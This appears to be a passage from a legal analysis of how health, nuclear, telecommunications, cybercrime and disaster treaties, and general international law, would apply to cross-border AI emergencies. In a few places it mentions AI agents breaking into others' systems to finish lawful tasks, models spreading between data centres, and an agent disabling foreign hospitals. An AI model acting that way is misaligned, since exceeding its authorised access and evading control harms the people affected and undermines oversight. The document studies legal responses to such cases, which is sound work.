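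The nuclear convention's requirement to notify "forthwith" is vaguer than the 24-hour deadline in the health rules, because nobody can say exactly when a state has missed it. The convention also has no equivalent of the WHO's verification procedure, so a state is not obliged to answer when the IAEA asks whether an unreported accident has occurred. States that disagree about their duties must first negotiate. Only after a year can one of them take the matter to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other has opted out. A ruling might settle who was at fault, but it would come long after the emergency had ended.

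Under the assistance convention, any party that needs help after a nuclear accident can ask for it, even if the accident happened elsewhere. A state asked for help must promptly say whether it can provide it and on what terms, but it may refuse. Parties also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send. The country receiving help directs the work on its own territory, which makes it easier for that country to let foreign teams in. The rapid-response teams that Wilkinson and colleagues propose for AI would need a similar rule, especially if they had to examine a company's confidential systems.

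As with disease, the duty applies whatever the cause, so it would cover an AI error that made a cross-border release likely. It would probably also cover an AI-assisted attack, although a government could argue that sabotage is not an "accident", which the convention doesn't define further. An AI error involving a nuclear weapon would normally fall outside the convention's list, and Article 3 makes notification of other nuclear accidents voluntary.

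The duty to notify also falls on the wrong state in some AI cases. If a model developed in one country damaged a reactor in another, the country with the reactor would have to notify its neighbours. The developer's country might know much more about what the model was doing and where it would cause damage next, but the convention would not require it to tell anyone, because developing AI is not one of the listed activities.

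The two sets of rules would apply to typical AI emergencies roughly as follows:

| Event | Health Regulations | Early notification convention |
|---|---|---|
| Someone releases a pathogen designed with AI | Apply in full to the outbreak | Does not apply |
| An AI error causes a reactor accident and fallout may cross a border | Apply if it may become an international health emergency | Applies |
| An AI-assisted attack makes a reactor shut down safely | Do not apply | Does not apply, because no release is likely |
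| An AI failure blacks out a region | State might notify, but the WHO could not declare unless disease threatened to spread abroad | Applies only if a reactor loses cooling and a release is likely |
| A model spreads through foreign networks | Do not apply | Does not apply |

### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

A blackout can lead to a nuclear accident. At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power that kept the reactors cool. Japan did not hide the accident, but it took a month to convey its full severity to other governments. It initially rated the accident at level 4 on the seven-level international scale, raised this to 5 a week after the earthquake, and raised it to 7, the level of Chernobyl, only on 12 April.

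The IAEA mainly relayed what Japan reported. In September 2011 its member states adopted an action plan that asked it to add its own analysis and forecasts in future emergencies. This is a good precedent for the extension view, since an existing body took on a larger emergency role within six months without a new treaty. But the IAEA already employed nuclear specialists who could do the work.

In 2017 the difficulty was that no country reported a release. In early October, laboratories across Europe found ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal not normally present in the air. On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 European member states for measurements and possible sources. It gathered the answers through its emergency information system and circulated a report on 13 October, which later leaked, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. The highest of about 400 readings was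 0.15 becquerels per cubic metre, measured in Romania on 30 September. ASN's *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a statement from the French nuclear regulator, said that no country had told the IAEA it was the source, although this was "required by the 1986 convention".

IRSN, the French radiation safety institute, estimated in November that the source had released between 100 and 300 trillion becquerels of ruthenium-106 during the last week of September, most plausibly between the Volga and the Urals (*Detection of Ruthenium-106 in France and in Europe*, 2017). Russia's weather service then reported that a station near the Mayak nuclear site in the southern Urals had measured 986 times the usual level. The next day, Russia denied any incident at its nuclear facilities and said the concentration posed little threat (*Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution*, 2017).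 An international commission later examined the evidence, but ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, regretted that the commission could not reach a joint conclusion.

Whether any state broke the convention is less clear than the French statement implies. The measured levels were harmless in most of Europe, so the state responsible could argue that its release had no safety significance for any other state. The better argument is that the duty also depends on what a release "may" do, and nobody near a leak of that size could have been sure where the wind would carry it. Still, the case shows that a significance threshold gives a reluctant government an excuse not to notify others, and the phrase "severe cross-border harm" in an AI protocol could do the same.

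European regulators also learnt a good deal without any notice from the source, because they had air filters in dozens of countries, an agency that could collect the readings in days, and models that could trace the cloud back to a region. This information system worked well even though the duty to notify had failed, but it could not identify the site or make anyone admit responsibility.

### Triggers, powers and willingness

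Governments agreed decades ago on what triggers the health and nuclear rules, so a lack of agreement, which Truby considers the main obstacle for AI, explains fairly little of what went wrong. Ebola was a listed disease and Guinea notified the WHO, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until 138 days later. The nuclear convention had a trigger and contact points, but no state used them to report the 2017 release. Vague triggers, such as "extraordinary" events and releases of "safety significance", did contribute, and clearer wording might have saved some time.

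The agencies' weak powers explain more of these failures. The WHO could not stop 43 states from closing their borders to travellers from the Ebola zone, and the IAEA could not visit the Urals to look for the source of the ruthenium. But stronger powers may not have been available, because states that reject even advisory amendments on grounds of sovereignty would be unlikely to join a treaty that let the WHO order their borders open. If they did join, they might well disobey during the next epidemic, when voters were frightened. In the 2017 ruthenium case, a power to inspect would have been more useful than a power to command, because other governments lacked the facts.

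Unwillingness is the most likely reason for the silence about the ruthenium, although no investigation proved who was responsible, and it also explains most of the travel bans. None of these causes fully explains the late Ebola declaration. The WHO had been warned, had the power to declare an emergency, and had no obvious interest in letting the disease spread. Its officials had to decide under uncertainty, and a false alarm would do harm, partly because they could expect governments to respond with restrictions that the WHO opposed. Agreeing on triggers can't remove the need for this judgment unless the triggers are so mechanical that they sometimes produce false alarms.

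This record supports writing a protocol for AI emergencies, but not relying on governments to report their own failures, since they could have much stronger reasons to stay silent about an AI failure than about a leak of ruthenium. The remedy is to copy the WHO's verification rule. A co-ordinator could then act on reports from companies, researchers or other states and require the government concerned to reply within a fixed time, probably much shorter than 24 hours.

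### The experts behind the rules

Both systems depend on permanent organisations. The WHO keeps contact points open around the clock, maintains a roster of experts and collects reports of outbreaks every day. The IAEA maintains a list of contacts and runs the system through which states exchanged their ruthenium readings. Without permanent staff, the people receiving a notice would be unable to tell a serious warning from a routine one.

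The WHO and the IAEA both existed long before their present emergency rules, so supporters of new institutions can cite them as evidence that such rules need a specialised agency behind them. Defenders of existing tools can reply that in an emergency both agencies mostly receive, check and pass on information, and that a small UN office could do the same for AI if the AI safety institutes lent it experts. This reply is reasonable for notification, but less so for the kind of judgment that delayed the Ebola declaration, because the borrowed experts would still work for governments with something at stake.

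The Health Regulations already have a place for such an office. If a notice to the WHO concerns matters within the competence of the IAEA or another intergovernmental organisation, the WHO must immediately inform that organisation. The WHO would inform the IAEA of a radiation accident, but if investigators suspected that an AI model had designed the pathogen behind an outbreak, governments would first have to decide which organisation was competent to receive the notice.

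## Whether telecommunications, cybercrime and disaster rules reach AI, and how well they have worked

Truby's other examples are the agreements on emergency satellite equipment and the contact points of the cybercrime conventions, and he draws on disaster law throughout his argument. These rules concern networks, crime and relief, so they come closer to covering blackouts and runaway models, which health and nuclear law mostly leave out. But most of these rules apply only when a government asks for help or decides to cut something off, and neither the newer cybercrime convention nor the planned disaster treaty is in force yet.

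### Emergency equipment under the Tampere Convention

Relief teams that bring satellite phones and radios into a disaster area may need import papers and frequency licences when the offices that issue them are barely working. The *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation and Relief Operations* (1998) addresses this problem. A government that needs help asks another state directly or through the UN Emergency Relief Coordinator, who must immediately pass the request on. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it will help and on what terms. The host country then quickly licenses the equipment or exempts it from licensing, waives taxes on it, and gives foreign staff immunity from arrest for acts connected with their work, as far as its national law permits. According to the Logistics Cluster's *Information and Communication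 Technology (ICT)*, these duties begin in practice once a country has declared an emergency and accepted UN assistance.

The convention's definition of a disaster is wide enough to include one caused by AI. It covers any serious disruption of the functioning of society that poses a significant, widespread threat to life, health, property or the environment, "whether caused by accident, nature or human activity". An AI failure that froze a region's payments or blacked out its power grid would probably qualify, and nobody would have to establish AI's role first. Because a threat to property is enough, the definition includes economic harm that the Health Regulations exclude.

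The convention is less useful before the damage starts. Its clauses on monitoring and sharing information cover natural hazards, health hazards and disasters, but it has no category for technological hazards. A model spreading quietly through foreign networks could count as a health hazard if it posed a significant threat to human life. Otherwise, these clauses would not apply until the model disrupted society.

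The help also has to concern telecommunications. The convention covers people, information, training and network capacity as well as equipment, so it would probably cover engineers sent to clean and restart a telephone network, but probably not a team sent to find out why a power company's AI had failed. For Truby's purposes, the main benefit would be radio and satellite links when officials no longer trusted their ordinary networks. But a government that suspected foreign software of causing the emergency might want to inspect foreign equipment before connecting it, and the convention allows it to refuse all or part of any help.

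Delegates from 75 countries adopted the convention unanimously in June 1998, but it did not take effect until January 2005. By March 2018 only 49 states, about a quarter of the world's total, had ratified it, and another 31 had signed but not ratified, according to the ITU's *Tampere Convention* page. Brazil, for example, signed in 1999 and is still listed without a ratification in Verdragenbank's *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication resources for Disaster Mitigation*, a list kept by the Dutch government.

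It is not clear whether any state has formally invoked the convention. The UN coordinator should know, because states that ask each other for help directly must also inform the coordinator. But a government can admit satellite equipment under its own law without mentioning the convention, so the rules may have had influence even if no state has invoked them. For AI, the convention shows at least that states have accepted a broad definition of disaster in a binding treaty. They gave up little by doing so, because the state in trouble decides whether to use the treaty.

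### Cutting off a dangerous service

The ITU constitution gives states much stronger powers. Article 34 lets a state cut off private telecommunications that "may appear dangerous to the security of the State", break its laws, or offend public order or decency. Article 35 lets it suspend international service altogether, or only for certain routes or kinds of traffic, whether outgoing, incoming or in transit.

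Most people reach an advanced AI model by sending data over the internet to a company's servers, often in another country. This is telecommunication in any ordinary sense, so a government that believed a foreign model was directing an attack on its hospitals could block the traffic without breaking the ITU constitution. The constitution covers traffic that "may appear" dangerous, which would let the government act on suspicion, before any damage occurred. A country whose cables only carried the traffic between two others could also suspend it under Article 35.

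Article 34 of the ITU constitution requires the state to comply with its national law. The constitution therefore removes an international objection to the block, but it does not give the state the domestic power to impose one. Truby's playbook does not provide that power either.

Whom a government must notify depends on which article it uses. Under Article 34, a government that stops a private telegram must notify the office that sent it, unless doing so would endanger national security. The article requires no notice for other private telecommunications. A government that suspends service under Article 35 must immediately notify every other member through the ITU's Secretary-General. A government that blocked one company's model could probably rely on Article 34 and notify no one. Blocking all AI traffic from a particular country would look more like a suspension under Article 35, so the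 government should notify every other member immediately.

Even a notice under Article 35 might not tell other governments much, because it has to report the suspension but not the reason. Governments could agree to give a reason, such as the suspected loss of control of an AI model, without a new treaty. The Secretary-General must already pass these notices to every member, so an AI protocol could use the same channel. Truby's article does not mention Article 35, which is a better example for the existing-tools view than the Tampere Convention.

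Blocking the traffic would still leave the model running on its servers. AI companies may also share data centres with banks and hospitals, so a crude block could cause the kind of damage the government feared. A general suspension would be even harder to defend if it interrupted emergency calls, since Article 40 gives absolute priority to telecommunications concerning safety of life. Article 36 protects the government from compensation claims by users, but it does not mention complaints by the company's home state.

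Article 47 partly addresses Truby's worry that people will stop trusting emergency broadcasts. Members agree to prevent false or deceptive distress, urgency, safety and identification signals, and to help locate the stations in their territory that transmit them. The article would clearly cover a false distress call made by radio with a cloned voice. It would do little against a faked video of a minister on social media, because it is one of the constitution's special provisions for radio.

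Governments already block foreign websites and apps under their own laws, so they can almost certainly act quickly. It is less clear how often they send the notice that Article 35 requires.

### How fast the cybercrime contact points answer

Police have a network of the kind that Truby wants for AI. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires each party to name a contact point available at all hours. The network is meant to give immediate assistance with investigations and proceedings, according to Eurojust's *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2022). The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) reports that 81 parties had contact points by November 2025. Police run 68 of the contact points, prosecutors run 19, and cybersecurity bodies run only three. Thirteen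 parties have more than one contact point.

The Council tests the network by sending a message to every contact point and timing the replies. Results for 68 countries come from the Council of Europe (2023) and from the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2024):

| Countries that had replied | 7 June 2023 | 19 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes | 24 | 24 |
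| Within 1 hour | 42 | 38 |
| Within 12 hours | 59 | 60 |
| Within 24 hours | 61 | 62 |
| All 68 | Within 6 days | Within 30 hours |

The slowest offices improved greatly between the tests, but the share that replied within an hour fell from 62% to 56%. With only two tests, this might be chance. These results are good for an ordinary investigation, and most of the offices would also meet the 24-hour notification deadline in the Health Regulations. The results are much less reassuring if a model is copying itself between data centres, because in 2024 nearly half the countries had not answered after an hour.

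The tests may also overstate how well the network works. Both took place on working days, a Wednesday and a Monday, so they did not check whether contact points respond at weekends, when round-the-clock availability matters most. They measured whether someone replied, rather than whether that person could do anything useful. The Council concluded in 2023 that not all contact points were "equally active".

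In practice, the network mainly handles requests to preserve data before a company deletes it. This would help in an AI emergency, since records of what a model did may be the only way to find out what went wrong. But the officer who answers will usually be trained to secure evidence and find suspects, and may not know how to contain a faulty model. A country could fix this without changing the treaty by giving its contact point the number of its AI safety institute.

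Money is a more immediate problem. Truby is right that governments already have this tool, but they still have to pay for it. The Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) records that the committee of parties depends on voluntary contributions, and that the project supporting it would run out of funds by January 2027. The same meeting discussed a new project to verify orders, requests and exchanges of data. This would matter a great deal for AI, because someone could use AI to imitate a foreign police force and ask a company to hand over its records or switch something off.

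The network also lacks China and Russia, which, unlike the United States, do not belong to the Budapest Convention. American and Chinese police could still try Interpol or diplomatic channels, but no cybercrime convention in force gives the two countries a shared contact network.

### When nobody intended the crime

Both the Budapest Convention and the newer UN convention define their main computer offences as intentional acts. They can cover a criminal who uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, because the criminal intends the intrusion. But suppose a company gives an agent a lawful task, and the agent breaks into someone else's system to complete it, as agents did in 2026. The company's staff did not intend the intrusion, and a court cannot convict the agent. The conventions would then not oblige any state to treat the intrusion as a crime.

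Staff who learned what the agent was doing and let it continue might have the required intent from that moment on. National law can also go further than the treaties and punish recklessness or negligence. But a state can also narrow what it punishes under the UN convention. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, Azerbaijan will punish illegal access under Article 7 only if someone breached security measures to obtain data or had another dishonest or criminal intent. That would clearly not cover an engineer who carelessly gave an agent too much freedom.

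The difficulty is more serious for a conviction than for a first call to a contact point. Police can open an investigation into an intrusion without knowing who or what is responsible. The Council of Europe's *AI-generated child sexual exploitation and sexual abuse material* (2026) notes that the Budapest Convention's powers to secure electronic evidence apply to any crime, not only computer offences, so police could also use them to investigate a possible homicide if people died. The contact points would therefore probably work at first, but the legal basis for using them would become doubtful once investigators established that no human had meant any harm. By that point, officials would understand the emergency much better but might need even more help from abroad.

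The Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026) gave a working group of the parties to the Budapest Convention until October 2026 to study offences committed "against and by means of AI systems" and whether current criminal law applies to them. It lists guidance notes and a record of good practice among the possible outcomes, and parties could adopt either quickly. Parties could usefully issue guidance that contact points should answer urgent requests about AI intrusions without first asking about intent. Guidance could not, however, remove the treaty's requirement of intent for a crime, and the words "by means of" still suggest a person using the system.

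### A UN convention with three ratifications

The UN Convention against Cybercrime would extend the system to many more countries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Like the Budapest Convention, it has 24-hour contact points and lets states ask for data to be preserved quickly while a formal request goes through (Diario Libre, *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito*, 2026). According to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*, the duty to cooperate covers only serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

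The UN cybercrime convention does not bind anyone yet, because it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories but only three ratifications, and the United States had not signed, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The three countries that had ratified it were Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Nicaragua's parliament approved it unanimously in early December, as ABC Color's *Asamblea Nacional de Nicaragua aprueba la Convención de la ONU* (2026) reports. Russia, which first proposed the treaty, planned to submit it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026). Because the convention is not in force, there is no record of how well its contact points work. Truby refers to "conventions" in the plural,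 but only one of the two has a working network so far.

Some governments already want to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise the intentional spread of false information with AI, and a broader Russian draft that includes the criminal use of AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap before they accept new offences. Anjum and Abdalla agree with them, pointing out that the convention is technologically neutral, so using AI to commit a crime does not change which crime it is.

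Offences that apply whatever tool is used can cover criminals who use AI, but not cases where no person had the required intent. The Chinese and Russian offences, as Anjum and Abdalla describe them, have the same gap, since both concern people who use AI for a forbidden purpose. China's proposal would also make some service providers liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services, which is a test of carelessness. A similar test for AI developers could cover a company that ignored signs that an agent was dangerous. But China's version still requires a criminal customer, and the EU opposes imposing treaty duties directly on companies.

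Propp also fears that a protocol would advance Russia's agenda of controlling information. That fear will probably make Western governments wary of any clause on AI, even one limited to emergencies. A UN meeting in January 2027 is due to consider whether to negotiate a protocol.

### A disaster treaty due in 2027

General disaster law is less developed than either of these fields. Batallas recounts in *When Disasters Strike, The World Still Wings It* how the League of Nations founded an International Relief Union nearly a century ago, which then faltered. In 2016 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted draft articles on protecting people in disasters. The General Assembly later committed, in resolution 79/128, to turning them into a binding treaty by the end of 2027.

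The draft articles define a disaster as a calamitous event, or series of events, that seriously disrupts the functioning of society by causing widespread loss of life, great human suffering, mass displacement, or large-scale material or environmental damage. The definition does not depend on the cause, so it could include a power failure caused by AI that killed hospital patients across a region. But the harm must already have happened, so a credible suspicion that a model has escaped would not qualify, and neither would most near misses. Batallas notes that the definition also excludes political and economic crises, which would probably rule out an AI-driven market crash or a coup based on faked videos.

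The draft articles require a state to seek outside help if a disaster manifestly exceeds its capacity to respond. This is very close to the capacity element in Truby's definition, and makes the draft articles a better model for an AI protocol than the Tampere Convention, which lets the state decide whether to ask for help. The affected state must still consent to foreign aid, but may not refuse it arbitrarily. Batallas observes that nobody has settled what "arbitrary" means. A government that turned away foreign AI experts because they might see military or commercial secrets could give a reason that many other governments would accept.

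The consent rule suits floods and earthquakes, where the damage and the response are usually in the same place. In an AI emergency, the people who need help may be in one country and the model in another. The affected state could admit foreign experts, but the draft articles would not entitle it to send its own experts to the developer's data centre. The treaty would therefore help much more with relief than with containment.

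The negotiations have made even the duty to help unlikely. According to *International Disaster Law*, a July 2026 commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, sovereignty and non-interference have received "overwhelming attention". States have stressed that an affected country has the right to request and consent to aid, and that other countries must be free to refuse to provide it. Batallas would instead require states to accept aid when refusing it would lead to deaths. He cites the IAEA's assistance convention as a precedent, but under that convention a state in trouble chooses whether to ask for help.

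Neither RSIS nor Batallas mentions any proposal to cover AI or technological disasters. Such a proposal may not be strictly necessary, because the definition already applies regardless of cause. But a sentence confirming that it includes failures of technology would still help by preventing an argument during an emergency. Supporters of the extension view could reasonably make this a priority, since the treaty is already under negotiation and has a deadline. Other additions, such as a duty to warn before any harm occurs, would be more valuable for AI but would probably meet the same sovereignty objections.

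Even if governments finish the disaster treaty by the deadline, it may not enter into force for years. The Tampere Convention took more than six years, and the UN cybercrime convention has received three of the forty ratifications it needs in just over a year. It is therefore probably unwise to rely on the disaster treaty for an AI emergency before 2030.

### What each set of rules covers

Only the health and nuclear rules require a state to warn others of the danger itself. Article 35 of the ITU constitution requires a government to give notice of what it has done to its own networks. The remaining rules take effect when a state requests help or evidence, or after a disaster has happened.

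| Regime | AI events covered as written | Who triggers it | What it obliges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Regulations | Outbreaks, including one from an AI-designed pathogen | The affected state notifies; the WHO's Director-General declares | Notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessment; its recommendations do not bind |
| Nuclear early notification convention | AI errors likely to cause a significant release across a border | The state where the accident happens | Notify the states at risk and the IAEA at once |
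| Tampere Convention | AI failures that seriously disrupt society | The state that needs telecommunications help | Other parties must answer promptly but may refuse; the host eases the entry of equipment |
| ITU constitution, Articles 34 and 35 | Traffic to or from an AI service; Article 34 requires apparent danger or illegality | Any member, under its national law | Article 35 requires immediate notice to all members; Article 34 requires none for internet traffic |
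| Budapest Convention | Intentional attacks that use AI; evidence of any crime | Investigators in any party | Keep a contact point open at all hours and assist with urgent requests |
| UN cybercrime convention (not in force) | Intentional attacks that use AI | Investigators in any party | Similar contact points; cooperation on serious crimes |
| Draft disaster articles (not binding) | AI failures that have already caused disaster-scale harm | The affected state | Seek help when unable to cope, and do not refuse it arbitrarily |

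## What general international law and the Security Council allow governments to do

If a country believed that a dangerous AI system was running abroad, and the host government refused to discuss it, most of these treaties would not help, and the country would have to rely on general international law or the Security Council. General international law gives the country a fairly good claim to a warning and an answer, but no right to inspect anything. Stopping the system from outside would probably break an obligation, so the country would need an excuse that international law recognises. The Council could order the host to shut the system down, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoed the order.

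### What the host state owes its neighbours

The duty to warn goes back to the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the first dispute the International Court of Justice decided. Two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. Although nobody proved who had laid the mines, the Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had warned no one. Albania kept a close watch on the strait, and lookouts on the shore would have seen anyone laying mines. The Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

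This helps with AI because Britain didn't have to show who caused the danger and could prove Albania's knowledge indirectly. But the Court refused to presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory, and a government may not know what a model in a private data centre is doing. After a warning from abroad, it normally would. Contact points therefore have a legal use as well as a practical one, because a message received by one would be good evidence of what the host government knew and when.

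In the same judgment, the Court also ruled that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel without Albania's consent, in order to collect the mines as evidence. The Court treated Albania's earlier failures as a mitigating circumstance. A country that broke into a foreign data centre to copy a model's records could expect a similar ruling.

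In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised paper-pulp mills on the river between them. The International Court of Justice explained that due diligence requires a government to pass suitable laws, enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise both private and public operators. Where an industrial project may seriously harm a neighbour's environment, the government must assess the effects beforehand. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duty under a river treaty to inform Argentina before authorising the mills, but it considered that finding a sufficient remedy, and the completed mill stayed open.

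In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court applied due diligence to harm from very many sources. It called the standard stringent and said that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters. It also held that a state cannot escape responsibility merely because others contributed to the damage. The opinion isn't binding, but it weakens two defences governments might try after an AI emergency, namely that a private company built the system and that several other countries hosted parts of it.

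Governments disagree about whether this duty applies to harm caused through computer networks. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said it does. The United States, Britain and Israel have doubted that state practice has established such a rule yet. A similar commitment in the UN's 2015 cyber norms is voluntary. The American position matters most because so many advanced models run on American servers. Even where the duty clearly applies, its content is uncertain. Plakokefalos (2013) describes due diligence as still elusive for cross-border environmental harm, a field with far more cases than AI.

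The International Law Commission's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* give the most detailed statement of what a host state should do. They cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad, including a small chance of disaster. Article 16 requires the host to prepare contingency plans, where appropriate together with the states likely to be affected. Article 17 requires it to notify those states of an emergency without delay, by the fastest means it has, and to give them all relevant information available.

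Article 11 is even more useful to a worried neighbour. If the neighbour has reasonable grounds to suspect a risk, it can send the host a documented explanation and ask for information. The host must either provide the information or explain within a reasonable time why it believes it need not. If the neighbour isn't satisfied, the two must consult. If the neighbour asks, the host must then arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This is the closest thing in general law to a right to demand information about an AI system and to have it paused. However, Article 14 lets the host withhold data vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, and a government could claim that this covers almost everything important about an advanced model.

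The articles also apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission had in mind consequences such as smoke, water and radiation, and wanted to exclude the effects of economic policy. If malicious data arrived through a cable from another country and switched off a ventilator, the patient's death would be physical harm, but the host state could argue that the data was not a physical link between the two countries. A reasonable court would probably still apply the articles to the death. It would have more trouble applying them to a frozen payment network, because they define harm as harm to people, property or the environment.

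The articles are also not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, notes that the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them. Parts of them probably restate duties that already bind every state, and Article 17 goes slightly beyond the Corfu Channel judgment. A neighbouring state would find it much harder to show that every state has accepted the request procedure in Article 11. Governments have accepted comparable planning duties for shared rivers, but according to a guide to the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 28*, they need contingency plans only "where necessary", because some rivers do not justify the expense.

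### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A state is not automatically responsible for what companies on its territory do. The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) attribute private conduct to a state mainly when national law empowers a company to exercise governmental authority, when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Courts often treat the Articles as a statement of customary law.

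The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua. It required effective control of the particular operations in question, and found that general funding, training and supplies were not enough. Licensing an AI developer, buying its products or testing its models would therefore not make the developer's conduct attributable to the state, but ordering the developer to use a model against foreign hospitals clearly would.

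If an army runs the system, attribution is simpler, because a state is responsible for its own organs even when they exceed their orders. Verfassungsblog (2024) quotes a UN expert group on autonomous weapons as stressing that "every internationally wrongful act of a state" entails that state's responsibility. A state would presumably also be responsible when its software, rather than a soldier, departs from its instructions.

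The occupation of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 shows how a government's legal responsibility can change within days. At first, Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy, but not for the conduct of the militants who seized it. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, Iran became responsible for the militants' conduct too. A host state might likewise become responsible for an AI system's attack on a rival state if it said the rival deserved the attack and kept the system running for that reason.

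In most AI emergencies none of this will apply, because the system will belong to criminals or to a company that wants it stopped. The injured country's main claim is then a breach of due diligence, because that concerns the host government's own failure to act. Such a breach is easier to prove than an attack, but it is a lesser wrong. The host would owe compensation only for damage that reasonable action would have prevented, which might exclude all damage from the first hour.

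### The conditions for acting without consent

Necessity and countermeasures both allow a state to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Necessity requires an emergency, but the affected state need not have done anything wrong, whereas countermeasures require that state to have broken the law first.

Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*, describes necessity as a customary rule that can excuse states in a pandemic or another major crisis. The conditions are in Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), and a state that pleads necessity must meet all of them:

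- *An essential interest.* Keeping hospitals running should qualify without much argument.
- *A grave and imminent peril.* A mere possibility is not enough. Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube in 1989, citing dangers to the environment, but the International Court of Justice rejected its plea in 1997, partly because the dangers were still uncertain.
- *The only way.* If a lawful alternative exists, the state must use it, even if it is slower to arrange or more expensive.
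- *No serious damage to other essential interests.* The state must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community.
- *No exclusion by the obligation itself.* Some treaties rule out the excuse, expressly or by implication.
- *No contribution to the situation.* A state that substantially helped to cause the emergency cannot rely on it.

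Necessity never excuses aggression or other breaches of the most basic rules of international law, and the excuse lasts only as long as the peril. A state that relies on it may still have to compensate others for their losses.

The condition that a state must not have contributed to the emergency is the most awkward one for AI. *The Impossibility of Noncontribution* (Diamond, 2021) discusses pandemics as a case that exposes weaknesses in the established law, and its title suggests how hard the condition may be to meet. Few countries have done everything they could to prepare for a pandemic or to protect their hospital computers, so a strict reading would deny the excuse to almost all of them. The Commission's commentary, under which incidental contributions do not count, is more lenient. But judges can apply the conditions very differently. Investment tribunals reached opposite conclusions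 about whether necessity excused Argentina's emergency measures after its financial collapse of 2001.

Countermeasures must meet more conditions. The injured state must be responding to an actual breach, and an honest but mistaken belief that one occurred is no defence. It may act only against the responsible state, and only to make that state comply, not to punish it. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and should, as far as possible, allow performance of the suspended obligation to resume. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must stop once the other state complies.

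The injured state must also call on the other state to comply, announce that it intends to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. Article 52 allows a state to skip the announcement and offer if it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights. For cyber operations, some governments go further and argue that they need not reveal a covert response in advance. This is understandable where a warning would let the target prepare, but secrecy makes it harder for the target to know what it must do to end the response.

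### A system in state A that disables hospitals in state B

Suppose an AI agent in a commercial data centre in state A is disabling hospital networks in state B. Emergency departments are turning ambulances away, and some patients have died. B's engineers have traced the traffic to the data centre, but don't know whether criminals are directing the agent or it is malfunctioning. B contacted A's government, A's police contact point and the data centre's owner three hours ago, and none of them has answered.

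B can take several steps without a legal excuse or proof that A has done anything wrong. It can disconnect its hospitals, block the traffic under Article 34 of the ITU constitution if its own law permits this, and shut down copies of the agent on servers inside its borders. It can order any company within its jurisdiction to stop supplying the data centre. It can also take unfriendly but lawful steps against A, known as retorsion, such as expelling diplomats or ending aid that no treaty requires. These measures will be enough if the agent needs a connection that B can cut, but not if it has already spread through computers in many countries.

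Next, B considers entering the data centre remotely and shutting the agent down. Lawyers disagree about whether this would be unlawful. Britain has said that it sees no specific rule of international law against violating sovereignty through a cyber operation that falls short of prohibited intervention or force, so under its view B might not need a legal excuse. France takes nearly the opposite view and may treat an unauthorised penetration of French systems as a breach of sovereignty.

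If B does need one, it can try countermeasures. It would argue that A knows about the attack, could have acted, and has broken its duty of due diligence by staying silent. The weak point is that A has had only three hours to respond. That is a long time while hospitals are failing, but A may reply that its officials were still checking whether the message was genuine, or that due diligence doesn't apply online. B bears the risk of being wrong, because its countermeasure would be unlawful if a tribunal later found that A was not in breach.

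Necessity avoids that risk, because B need not prove any fault by A. The peril is obviously grave and has already begun. B would have to show that blocking the traffic had failed or could not work, and that its intrusion would not seriously damage something equally vital in A. If the same data centre ran A's hospitals, shutting down the whole site would probably fail that condition, but deleting a single agent might meet it. B would also have to show that its own neglect had not substantially caused the crisis.

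The excuse available therefore depends on A's conduct:

| What state A has done | Countermeasures against A | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the attack | Available | Available if every condition is met |
| Knew about the attack and chose to do nothing | Available if the duty of due diligence applies to networks | Available if every condition is met |
| Tried hard to stop the system, but failed | Not available, since A has probably met its duty | Available, though A may simply consent to help |
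| Had no reason to know | Not available until A learns and fails to act | Available if every condition is met |

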